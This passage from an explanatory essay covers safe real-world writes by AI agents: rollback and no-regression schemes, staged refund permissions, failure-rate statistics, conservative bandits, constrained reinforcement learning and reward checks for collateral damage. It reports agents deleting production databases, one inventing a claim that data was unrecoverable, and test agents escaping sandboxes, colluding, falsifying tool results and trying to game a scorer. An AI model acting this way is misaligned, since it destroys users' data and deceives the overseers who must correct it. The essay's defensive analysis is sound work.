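Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on retail tasks from τ-bench, with artificial faults in 30% of tool calls. It completed 57% of 30 tasks without leaving stray effects, while most other methods completed between 0% and 7%. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work completed 53%, which is not significantly different from Atomix's result. The stronger reason to choose Atomix over ordinary checkpoints is therefore its handling of irreversible effects. In a separate test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not have been sent and released all 500 that should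 have.

These results depend on correct labels. If a developer wrongly marks an email as reversible, Atomix sends it immediately. Holding an effect also only delays the point after which it can't be rolled back. *Cordon* (2026), which also holds effects until commit, no longer treats an effect as recoverable state once it is released, so any later correction has to be a compensating action.

### STRATUS and the no-regression rule

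Repairing a cloud service requires an agent to change a system that is already failing. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of agents that detect a fault, diagnose it and try repairs, with one agent responsible for undoing failed attempts. They call their safety rule "transactional no-regression". It measures the severity of a state $s$ as

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

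where $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ the number of broken service guarantees and $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines. The weights $w_1$ to $w_3$ set how much each counts, and a complete outage has infinite severity.

Before a repair, STRATUS records the system's state. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. It keeps the changes if the severity is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes them all. In one repair in the paper, the severity rose from 15 to 24 and then to 30 because the agent installed a faulty software image, so STRATUS returned the system to 15. In another, the severity rose from 12 to 18 while the agent moved work off a machine, then fell to 9, so STRATUS kept the changes. A rule that stopped the agent as soon as the severity rose would have prevented that repair.

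Each attempt either ends at a severity no higher than where it started or is undone. A series of attempts therefore can't leave the system worse than it started, if the undo is exact and nobody else changes the system in the meantime. To make an exact undo possible, STRATUS rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

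The guarantee doesn't cover every kind of harm. Chen and colleagues call the values of 24 and 30 "hidden" because the other agents don't see them, but customers of a live service would notice the disruption. The limit of 20 commands doesn't cap how severe that disruption can become. The formula also counts only alerts, guarantees and machines, so if a repair deleted old order records without triggering an alert, STRATUS would keep the change.

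The tests used emulated cloud systems with deliberately introduced faults. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems (69.2%) in the AIOpsLab benchmark, compared with 46.2% for the next best agent. Comparing STRATUS with two reduced versions of itself shows how much the undo step contributed.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
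| Retry from wherever the last attempt ended | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying without undoing was slower and more expensive than the full method, yet it solved only one more problem than a single attempt. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs made the system harder to fix. The test covered only 13 problems, but a difference of six is large enough to take seriously.

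On another benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, while the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%. This result is less convincing because, in eight problems, STRATUS took advantage of the artificial fault disappearing when the affected program restarted. A wrong setting or a broken disk would remain after a restart.

More recent results also favour undo-and-retry. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 harder problems, with background disturbances and several kinds of simultaneous failure. Repair rates ranged from 40.4% to 78.5%, and STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. The two papers share several authors, so an independent test would be useful.

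STRATUS doesn't train its models. Its experiments show that undo helps an agent search for a repair, but they don't show that the agent does better on the next fault.

### When restoring the past deletes good data

An exact rollback can cause damage if other people use the system. Suppose a shop takes a checkpoint at 10:00, and at 10:07 the agent wrongly cancels 12 orders. In those seven minutes, 40 customers placed new orders. If the shop restores the 10:00 state immediately, it recovers the 12 orders and deletes the 40 new ones. Another company has already processed the payments for the new orders, so those customers have paid for orders that the shop no longer has on record.

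The loss grows until someone acts. If orders keep arriving at the same rate and the shop notices the error at 10:28, restoring the checkpoint deletes

$$\frac{40}{7} \times 28 = 160$$

orders. A checkpoint immediately before the agent's action would help. If the check then takes 30 seconds, a rollback deletes about three orders. It can't help with an error that the check misses.

Selective undo reverses only the agent's changes. Planarian does this for databases by saving the old values of the rows concerned before each change and recording which rows were affected afterward. Both steps belong to the same transaction as the change, so the database can't make the change without keeping the record. To undo a change, Planarian restores the old values and deletes any rows the agent added. STRATUS keeps a similar record for cloud resources, as a stack of commands with the state each one replaced,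 and undoes them starting with the latest.

| | Restore the whole database to 10:00 | Reverse only the agent's changes |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 new orders | Lost | Kept |
| Changes missing from the agent's log | Reversed | Still there |
| A record that a clerk has since corrected | The correction is lost | The correction may be lost, unless the system checks for it |
| What the shop needs | A complete earlier copy | A complete log and a way to reverse each change |

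An agent's mistake is hard to undo once other people have acted on it. Suppose the agent wrongly changes the stock of water bottles from 0 to 5 and a customer buys one, so the record shows 4. Subtracting the agent's 5 gives −1, and restoring the old value gives 0. Either way, the shop has an order it can't fill and must contact the customer. A cautious system would restore a value only if it still matches what the agent wrote, and refer all other cases to a clerk.

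Planarian and STRATUS both rely on assumptions that don't hold in a busy shop. Planarian assumes that no other user changes the data the agent works with. STRATUS lets only one of its own agents write at a time and has no way to deal with other writers.

Whole-state restore is still useful when the log is incomplete or nobody understands what went wrong. The shop can restore the old copy alongside the live database, so that an engineer can recover the 12 cancelled orders from the copy without losing the 40 new ones.

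### When recovery depends on a backup

In July 2025, a programming agent from the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, without permission and told him that the data couldn't be restored. According to IT Brew, a Replit spokesperson said that checkpoints had reversed the deletion and that the agent had made up its answer. Replit then changed the agent so that it searches the company's documentation before answering such questions. This account comes from the company whose product failed, but it shows why nobody should rely on an agent to judge whether its own damage is permanent. A user who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the data by hand, or kept working and made the restore harder.

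The opposite problem is a backup that doesn't work. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the edit. After an investigation, the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI, so the agent's role remains in dispute, but there is no dispute that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, but the company has to re-edit the whole season, and Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

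A separate copy saved the files in a smaller case. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how Claude deleted a professor's current syllabus and a year of lecture notes when it was supposed to update page numbers. Claude reported the deletion accurately and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox, an online storage service, which later proved possible. The article also mentions an agent that deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds in April. A person can't step in that quickly, so recovery depends on copies made beforehand. The shop can test its copies by restoring one to a spare server before it gives the agent write access.

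## Moving from isolated trials to real writes

Tested backups limit the damage from a bad write, but the shop still has to decide how many real refunds its agent should issue, and when. To find out whether customers spend store credit or dispute the original charge, the shop has to offer credit to some real customers, and some of those offers may cost it money. It can limit this cost by learning as much as possible from isolated trials first, then allowing real writes a few at a time.

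### Five levels of permission

GitHub recommends that its programming agents move to live writes in stages. A workflow first only reports, then previews its writes, then writes to a shadow target if the write path needs testing, and finally writes to the live system. GitHub bases each move on trust, since a workflow can be useful long before anyone should let it act on live data. GitHub sets no numerical thresholds for moving to the next stage.

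For a refund agent, it makes sense to add two levels before full permission, because the shop may not recover money it has refunded.

| Level | What happens to a refund | Evidence that justifies the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | The agent writes down its choice and a clerk decides | Clerks accept most proposals, and the rejected ones show no dangerous pattern |
| Writes to a copy | The refund runs on a database branch and a payment test account | The right records change, and the system refuses duplicates and excessive amounts |
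| Reviewed commits | A clerk inspects the resulting changes and releases them | Clerks rarely reject a change, and real payments succeed as often as test payments did |
| Small real writes | Refunds of up to $20 go out without review, with a daily limit | Hundreds of refunds without a failure, counted after customers have had time to dispute them |
| Wider permission | The limit rises, or the agent may use a new kind of action | New evidence for each larger amount or new action |

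Evidence from one level can't replace evidence from the next. A sensible proposal can still fail because the agent enters the amount in the wrong field, which a trial on a copy would reveal. If a refund works on a copy, it may still annoy the customer, which the shop can't see until the third level.

The fourth level needs a limit on the number of refunds as well as their size. An agent that may issue $20 refunds without a daily limit could issue 500 of them, or $10,000, before anyone checked. A limit of 50 a day would cap the loss at $1,000 a day.

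Permission should also be easy to withdraw. If the shop installs a new model, changes its returns policy or switches payment companies, the earlier evidence comes from a system that no longer exists. The agent can then go back a level or two until it has built a new record.

### Reviewing changes before they take effect

At the third level, the clerk needs to see what the agent's actions changed, which may be hard to guess from the commands it ran. YoloFS, the file system built by Zhong and colleagues, holds all the agent's changes in a staging area and shows the user the net delta, meaning the files that the session as a whole added, changed, deleted or renamed. Only the user can commit the delta, because the file system rejects commit requests from the agent's own processes.

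Zhong and colleagues have good reason to prefer reviewing a command's effects over approving the command itself. In their full collection of 290 reports, which includes weaknesses that had not yet caused harm, problems with user approval contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

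To test the alternative, the researchers built 11 small projects in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Claude Code, working normally, avoided the damage in only one project, where it inspected the program first and asked the user. With YoloFS, it received a list of changed files after every command and could restore an earlier snapshot. It noticed and reversed the damage in eight projects without being told to look for any.

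In the other three, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to be part of the task. One installation script overwrote the project's settings with standard ones, and the agent judged the result safe. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. But these are the cases a person is most likely to miss too. The experiment didn't test whether people would notice them, because a script answered the permission prompts instead of human reviewers.

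The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code. In a separate speed test, the final delta contained more than 100,000 files, too many for anyone to read one by one. A clerk with 5,000 corrected addresses to approve could check a random sample of 60. If 5% of the corrections were wrong, the chance of finding no error would be about $0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$, so a clean sample is fairly strong evidence of a lower error rate. But a sample can easily miss one disastrous change, so the clerk should also see every deletion, every large payment and every change to a table that the task didn't involve.

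What the agent learns depends partly on how detailed the clerk's verdict is. If the clerk rejects a batch of 500 corrections because of one error, and training gives the whole batch a reward of zero, the agent is penalized for 499 correct changes. The agent gets a much better learning signal if the clerk marks the row that contains the error.

Reviewing effects may also reduce interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it succeeded about equally often (99% and 98%). OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS, because it runs commands in a sandbox and asks only when one has to run outside it. A script answered the prompts and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so a more cautious person would probably see more prompts.

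YoloFS prompts the user mainly about files outside the project. For each location, the user can allow everything, require approval for writes, permit only reads or block all access. The user can change these rules while the agent works. The shop could use a similar scheme for its fourth and fifth levels. Refunds under $20 would go through, larger ones would need approval, and the agent could never delete a customer's record.

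### How much 300 successful refunds prove

Suppose the agent issues 300 small refunds without review and none of them fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any number of writes $n$, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with a perfect record at this confidence level satisfies

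$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, 30 writes without a failure support a failure rate below about 10%, and 3,000 support a rate below about 0.1%.

The test is strict enough that a fairly good agent will often fail it. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 refunds without a failure. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The shop could instead plan a test that allows one failure, which takes about 473 refunds to support the same 1% limit. The shop should choose the length beforehand, because extending the test until the results look good makes it more likely to approve a bad agent.

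The calculation also assumes that the writes are independent and typical of future ones. Three hundred refunds on one quiet afternoon may all succeed because they share the same conditions, and a fault at the payment company could have made them all fail. Small refunds for water bottles reveal little about a $2,000 claim for furniture. If customers can dispute a refund decision for several weeks, this week's refunds don't count as successes yet.

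A low failure rate may not be enough if each failure is expensive. At a rate of 1%, 10,000 refunds a year would include about 100 failures. With a limit of $20 per refund, those failures could cost up to $2,000. If the shop then raises the limit to $500 based on the same record, they could cost up to $50,000.

Learning causes a further problem. If an agent changes its behaviour after every refund, even a perfect test record describes a mixture of versions, most of which the shop no longer uses.

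### Paying for real trials from a budget

Requiring no failures makes sense for routine refunds, but the shop can't test store credit without accepting that some offers will go badly. It can set a budget for those losses instead. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies how an agent should explore under such a budget. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the result of the one it chose. The paper's example is a web company that wants to test new page content but can't afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level at any time.

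One option is the default, whose average reward $\mu_0$ is known from long use. The agent may lose at most a fraction $a$ of what the default would have earned. After $t$ actions, its remaining budget is

$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} - (1-a)\,\mu_0\, t$$

where $\mu_{I_s}$ is the average reward of the option chosen at step $s$. The budget must never fall below zero.

Let $a$ be 5%, and suppose that failed trials earn nothing and all other actions earn the default reward. With $f$ failures in 1,000 actions, the constraint is

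$$(1{,}000 - f)\,\mu_0 \ge 0.95 \times 1{,}000\,\mu_0$$

so the agent can afford at most 50 failures. It can't have them all at the start, because the constraint applies at every step. Each default action adds 5% of $\mu_0$ to the budget and each failure removes 95%, so the agent needs 19 ordinary refunds before it can risk its first failed trial.

The agent doesn't know in advance which trials will fail. The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, Conservative UCB, handles this as follows:

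1. For each alternative, it uses the results so far to calculate a range of plausible average rewards.
2. It selects the option whose range reaches highest.
3. It calculates what the budget would be after that choice if every alternative it has used were as bad as the bottom of its range.
4. If the budget would still be at least zero, it tries the option. Otherwise it takes the default action and saves up.

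The standard measure of what this caution costs is regret, the difference between the reward the agent collects and what it would have collected by always choosing the best option. With $K$ alternatives and $n$ actions, the regret of Conservative UCB grows at most in proportion to

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{a\,\mu_0}$$

where $L$ is a term that grows only logarithmically. An ordinary bandit algorithm already has the first part, and the second is the price of the constraint. A simpler method takes only default actions until it has saved enough for the worst possible exploration, then explores freely. This multiplies the regret guarantee by about $1/(a\mu_0)$ instead of adding to it.

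For one alternative, a default reward of 0.5 and $a$ of 5%, $1/(a\mu_0)$ is 40. The comparison below leaves out the guarantees' constants and logarithms. It shows how regret grows but doesn't predict an actual loss.

| Actions | No constraint | Conservative UCB | Save first, then explore |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 100 | 140 | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,040 | 40,000 |

For a long-running service, the constraint is therefore cheap if the agent mixes saving and exploring. Halving the allowed loss doubles the added term. Wu and colleagues also prove that the added cost is unavoidable in the worst case, apart from the logarithmic factor. With enough actions, any algorithm that keeps the constraint has, in some environment, a regret of at least

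$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{(16e+8)\,a\,\mu_0},\ \frac{\sqrt{Kn}}{\sqrt{16e+8}}\right\}$$

This holds even if the constraint applies only to the final total. In the paper's simulations, though, an algorithm that had to meet the constraint only at the end did better, because it could explore early while its budget was still negative. The simulations used five options with average rewards between 0.4 and 0.6. With a 10% allowance, Conservative UCB eventually did almost as well as the unconstrained algorithm.

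In the earlier example of two shops, Shop B earns 0.5 from each cash refund and nothing from store credit. With a 5% allowance, it could give credit to 50 of its next 1,000 customers, which would lower its total earnings from 500 to 475. If customers differ in how they react, 50 outcomes are enough to estimate the share who dispute the charge with a standard error of 7 percentage points or less.

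The budget protects total reward, so it gives little protection against rare, expensive mistakes. Wu and colleagues assume average rewards between 0 and 1, so the worst an option can do on average is earn nothing. If a failure instead costs the shop ten times what an ordinary refund earns, the same 5% covers only four failures in 1,000 actions. The budget also depends on knowing the results. While credits can still be disputed, a cautious shop would count each one as a failure and restore the money to the budget later.

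Customers also differ, so the best choice for one may be wrong for another. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the constraint to decisions that depend on the details of each case, and covers a default whose reward is not known in advance. *Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits* (2019) does the same for an agent that picks several options at once. The constraint also adds a term to the regret bound there, and that term grows much more slowly than the bound.

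### Staying safe when actions affect each other

Bandit methods treat each decision as separate, but a refund agent that asks for a photograph changes what the customer does next. Constrained reinforcement learning accounts for these effects across a sequence of decisions. Each action has a reward and a cost, such as money lost to wrongful refunds, and the agent's policy must keep the expected cost below a limit.

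*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) presents C-UCRL, an algorithm that stays within the limit while it learns. It needs a baseline policy that is already safe. In each round it follows the baseline for a fixed number of steps, estimates the reward and cost of every action, and then switches to the best policy that appears safe. Where its estimates are uncertain, it assumes high rewards and high costs, so it favors uncertain actions only if they would stay within the limit even at the highest cost it assumes. Each round is longer than the last, so the baseline takes up a shrinking share.

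With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that C-UCRL uses meets the limit, and its regret over $T$ steps grows at most in proportion to

$$T^{3/4}\sqrt{\log(T/\delta)}$$

Good unconstrained algorithms achieve a rate of about $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million steps, $T^{3/4}$ is about 31,600 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. The schedule may explain the difference. After $T$ steps the agent has followed the baseline for a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, enough to estimate costs to within about $T^{-1/4}$. An error of that size on each of $T$ steps adds up to $T^{3/4}$.

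C-UCRL also assumes that the agent knows how likely each action is to lead to each next state. For a refund agent, this would mean knowing how customers respond to store credit, which is what the shop is trying to find out.

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) removes this assumption and still recovers the better rate. Its algorithm, also called DOPE, adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions but assumes their costs are high, to stay within the limit. The table compares its guarantee with those of two earlier algorithms after $K$ episodes, for tasks of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The safety margin $m$ is the permitted cost minus the baseline's cost.

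| Algorithm | Exceeds the cost limit while learning? | Regret bound, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Yes, by a total that can also grow with $\sqrt{K}$ | $H^2 S\sqrt{AK}$ |
| OptPessLP | No, with high probability | $(H^3/m)\sqrt{S^3AK}$ |
| DOPE | No, with high probability | $(H^3/m)\,S\sqrt{AK}$ |

DOPE's bound is $H/m$ times that of OptCMDP. For a ten-step task ($H = 10$) with a permitted cost of 2 and a baseline cost of 1 ($m = 1$), staying safe during learning makes the bound ten times larger. With a baseline cost of 1.9, the bound is 100 times larger. These are upper bounds, so the real losses may be much smaller, but it makes sense that they would grow as the baseline's cost nears the limit. For example, a shop whose clerks already lose nearly as much to mistaken refunds as it can tolerate has little room to experiment.

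Too much caution can also prevent learning. When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPessLP, it kept choosing the baseline for long periods, and its regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes for a long time. Its formal guarantee is only a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ worse than DOPE's, so a good bound does not ensure that an agent will learn at a useful speed.

These algorithms keep a separate estimate for every state, which is impossible when states are images or conversations. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks instead. Its method, SOOPER, explores with a new policy but switches to an older, safe one when the cost could reach a set limit. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy, and it takes the action only if the sum is below the limit.

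Suppose the shop tolerates $500 a week in mistaken refunds and has already lost $430. The agent proposes a $54 refund that could be a mistake, and the standard rules might lose another $30 by the end of the week. The total could reach $514, so the agent follows the standard rules instead.

SOOPER also trains the new policy in a learned simulation, where a run ends as soon as the safe policy would take over. The agent then receives only a cautious estimate of what the safe policy would have earned, so it has a reason to find better routes that never trigger the handover. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings in two tasks, the agent continued to accumulate high costs.

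In five simulated tasks where the physics differed from those in earlier training, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout and did at least as well as every other method that stayed within it. It then learned on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres. Over five repetitions, it roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy without exceeding the limit.

The experiments also show how caution and exploration interact. In a pole-balancing task, more pessimistic cost estimates kept the agent within the limit with little loss of reward, which Wendl and colleagues call an inherent trade-off. A medium exploration bonus worked best, because the agent missed better policies when the bonus was low and wasted trials when it was high.

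The choice of fallback also affected learning speed. In a navigation task, an agent whose fallback only braked stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose fallback could steer towards the goal. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that a refund agent should fall back on the shop's usual rules instead of stopping.

Robot experiments are indirect evidence for a shop. The car returned to a starting position after each run, and Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem. The guarantee also assumes a fallback that keeps expected costs within the limit. The shop's usual rules can stop further losses but can't recover money the agent has already sent.

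### Keeping untested lessons out of memory

A trial that never touches the live database can still damage the agent's memory. New lessons, such as "offer store credit", therefore need their own branch, or some other quarantine, until someone has checked them.

The in-browser database in *Zeta-Lite* lets an agent store new lessons on a branch. After an inspection, one command merges the branch and another discards it. Rebasing the branch lets the agent test its lessons together with whatever has entered the main memory since the branch was created.

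The preview version of August 2026 can't save a database with open branches, so the agent has to merge or discard them first. This is a serious limitation for lessons that need weeks of evidence. A lesson about store credit should wait until customers have had time to dispute the charge, but the user may close the browser that evening. For now, a column that marks each lesson as "untested" or "approved" would be more practical, as long as the working agent can retrieve only approved ones. The published measurements cover the database's speed and its handling of simultaneous transactions, not whether branching memory makes an agent safer.

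A shop could handle a new lesson in five steps:

1. The agent saves it in quarantine with its source, including whether the outcome was real, simulated or invented by a shadow layer.
2. Only agents in isolated trials may use it.
3. The shop runs the same test cases with and without the lesson, including cases where it should make no difference.
4. If the lesson depends on how customers or banks react, it waits for results from small real writes.
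5. The shop approves it and keeps the previous version of the memory.

The third step should look for side effects as well as better scores. The shop could check whether a lesson makes the agent offer unwanted refunds by running 150 test conversations in which the customer never asks for one. If the agent offers none, the rule of three suggests it would offer them in fewer than about 2% of similar conversations. Glean's check for agreement between several attempts can't replace these tests.

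Lessons can also conflict. "Always ask for a photograph" and "never ask regular customers for a photograph" are separate rows, so a database would merge them without reporting a conflict. The shop therefore has to test the combined memory as well as each lesson. If a lesson later proves wrong, the shop also has to find any lessons the agent derived from it, which is possible only if the agent recorded where each one came from.

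If the agent learns by updating its weights, the shop can train a copy of the model and keep the old one in service until the copy passes the same tests. The shop can't easily remove one lesson from the new weights, so after a bad result it usually has to go back to the old version and lose the good lessons too.

Approving lessons in batches also gives each version of the agent a longer record of real writes. Suppose the agent makes 30 small refunds a day without a failure. If the shop updates the agent's memory every night, each version has a record of only 30 refunds, which supports a failure rate below about 10%. If the shop updates it every ten days, the agent learns more slowly, but each version can reach 300 refunds, which supports a rate below about 1%.

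## How isolation fails and what agents learn inside it

Small real writes are a controlled risk only if all the agent's other writes stay in the branch or sandbox. In 2026, several agents changed or broke into systems that their users or developers thought they couldn't reach. Even when isolation works, an agent that practises where all damage is erased after each run may learn to be careless.

### One credential for staging and production

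PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, found a mismatched credential during a routine task for the company. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, which draws on posts by the founder, Jeremy Crane, reports that the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent assumed that the request would affect only staging, the practice copy of the system, but the production database was deleted within nine seconds.

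Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token had access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offers tokens for a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. One token could therefore destroy both staging and production, even though they were separate systems.

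Reports differ on how much PocketOS lost, mainly because they appeared at different times. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of data and all volume-level backups. Crane explained that Railway stored those backups on the deleted volume. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) later reported that Railway had restored the data "apparently in full", and quoted a message from Crane dated 27 April. Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all its data back.

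Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used to recover the data. He writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. Railway now waits 48 hours before it carries out any deletion, a delay that previously applied only in the dashboard.

A similar case in July ended worse. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and that backups recovered only part of the data.

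The shop can fix this by giving the refund agent a credential that can write only to the agent's own branch. The keys to the live database and its backups belong in a separate process whose files the agent can't read. To test the isolation, the shop can use the agent's credential to try to delete a dummy record in the live database. If the deletion succeeds, the agent isn't isolated, even if the shop has set up the branches carefully.

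### A service that all the sandboxes shared

Narrow credentials don't help if the agent can break the software that enforces them. In July 2026, agents escaped their sandboxes while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the escape to an internal service from which the sandboxes could install software. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the service did. The agents exploited flaws in it to reach the internet and exchange messages with agents in other sandboxes. Giving each run its own sandbox therefore didn't isolate the runs from one another. In training, such a channel would also distort the learning signal, because an agent could be rewarded for an answer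 another agent had found.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research carried out an independent investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of them recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Their main aim was to find out how the test's scorer worked, so they could make it accept answers obtained by cheating.

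The attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer also checked how they had found them.

Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident.

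The independent findings have limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the main model involved. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. At least 96 transcripts contained tool results that the agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments, which is another reason to keep logs out of the agent's reach.

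Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. One of its teams had seen forbidden messages and internet access in late May. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs, but not in these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may benefit from hindsight, since OpenAI used what it learned about the incident to improve its monitoring.

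OpenAI now requires such monitoring in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Half an hour may be enough to stop an attack that takes days, but it wouldn't have saved the PocketOS database. To prevent quick, destructive actions, a monitor has to block the call before it runs.

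### A test environment with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs from its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations in six of those runs, spread over three incidents. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models didn't have to break out of anything.

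Anthropic later corrected this account. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. In one incident, malicious software from a model ran on 15 real systems. In another, a model downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records, the kind of damage write isolation should prevent.

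Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, 3,000 independent trials would have about an 88% chance of producing no such incident, so a series without incidents can't replace a direct check of the boundary.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out such checks for outside testers. Before every evaluation, they should verify the sandbox's isolation and have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that each task can be solved. A shop could run the same checks before training its refund agent, including checking that test payments can't reach the live payment service.

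### Training time lost

Repairs to the boundary also interrupted learning. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first pause, which applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI planned to release. On 26 August, the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. In another August update, OpenAI said a significant number of jobs would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure environments.

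Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause. Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and, according to the company, covered higher-risk training environments for unreleased models. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated monitor.

Anthropic had dealt with flawed training environments before the July disclosures. In February, it discarded three days of training after a model began to exploit its reward. In April, it froze changes to the environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the software behind them. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including broken tasks and rewards a model could earn by cheating.

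A two-week pause takes up

$$\frac{14}{365} \approx 3.8\%$$

of a year. If stricter isolation prevented one such pause a year, it would therefore save training time as long as it slowed the training by less than about 3.8%. This comparison leaves out the harm to other organisations, so it understates the value of isolation. It also assumes that the pause stops all training, while the actual pauses affected only part of it.

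### When a reset hides the damage

An agent can learn a bad habit even in a perfectly isolated branch. Suppose the refund agent has to correct the delivery address on one order. The careful method is to find the order and edit it, which succeeds 90% of the time. A quicker method is to delete all of the customer's orders and recreate that one, which succeeds 95% of the time. If the reward depends only on that order, training favours the quicker method. The shop discards the branch after each run, so the next run starts with all the orders back in place, but in the live database the other orders would stay deleted.

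To avoid this, the shop has to calculate the reward from the whole delta before discarding the branch. AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps, takes this approach by comparing the apps' databases before and after a run. It tests both for the changes the task requires and for "collateral damage", meaning changes the task didn't call for. The agent may take any route to the goal, as long as it leaves unrelated data alone.

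A shop could write the same kind of rule. Let $\Delta$ be the set of changes in the agent's delta, $Q$ the required changes and $P$ all permitted changes, including the required ones. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Q \subseteq \Delta \subseteq P \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the cracked water bottle, the check might look like this.

| Change in the delta | Status |
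|---|---|
| Order status goes from "delivered" to "return requested" | Required |
| New refund record for $54.04 | Required |
| New "last modified" time on the order | Permitted |
| Another order disappears | Not permitted, so the reward is 0 |

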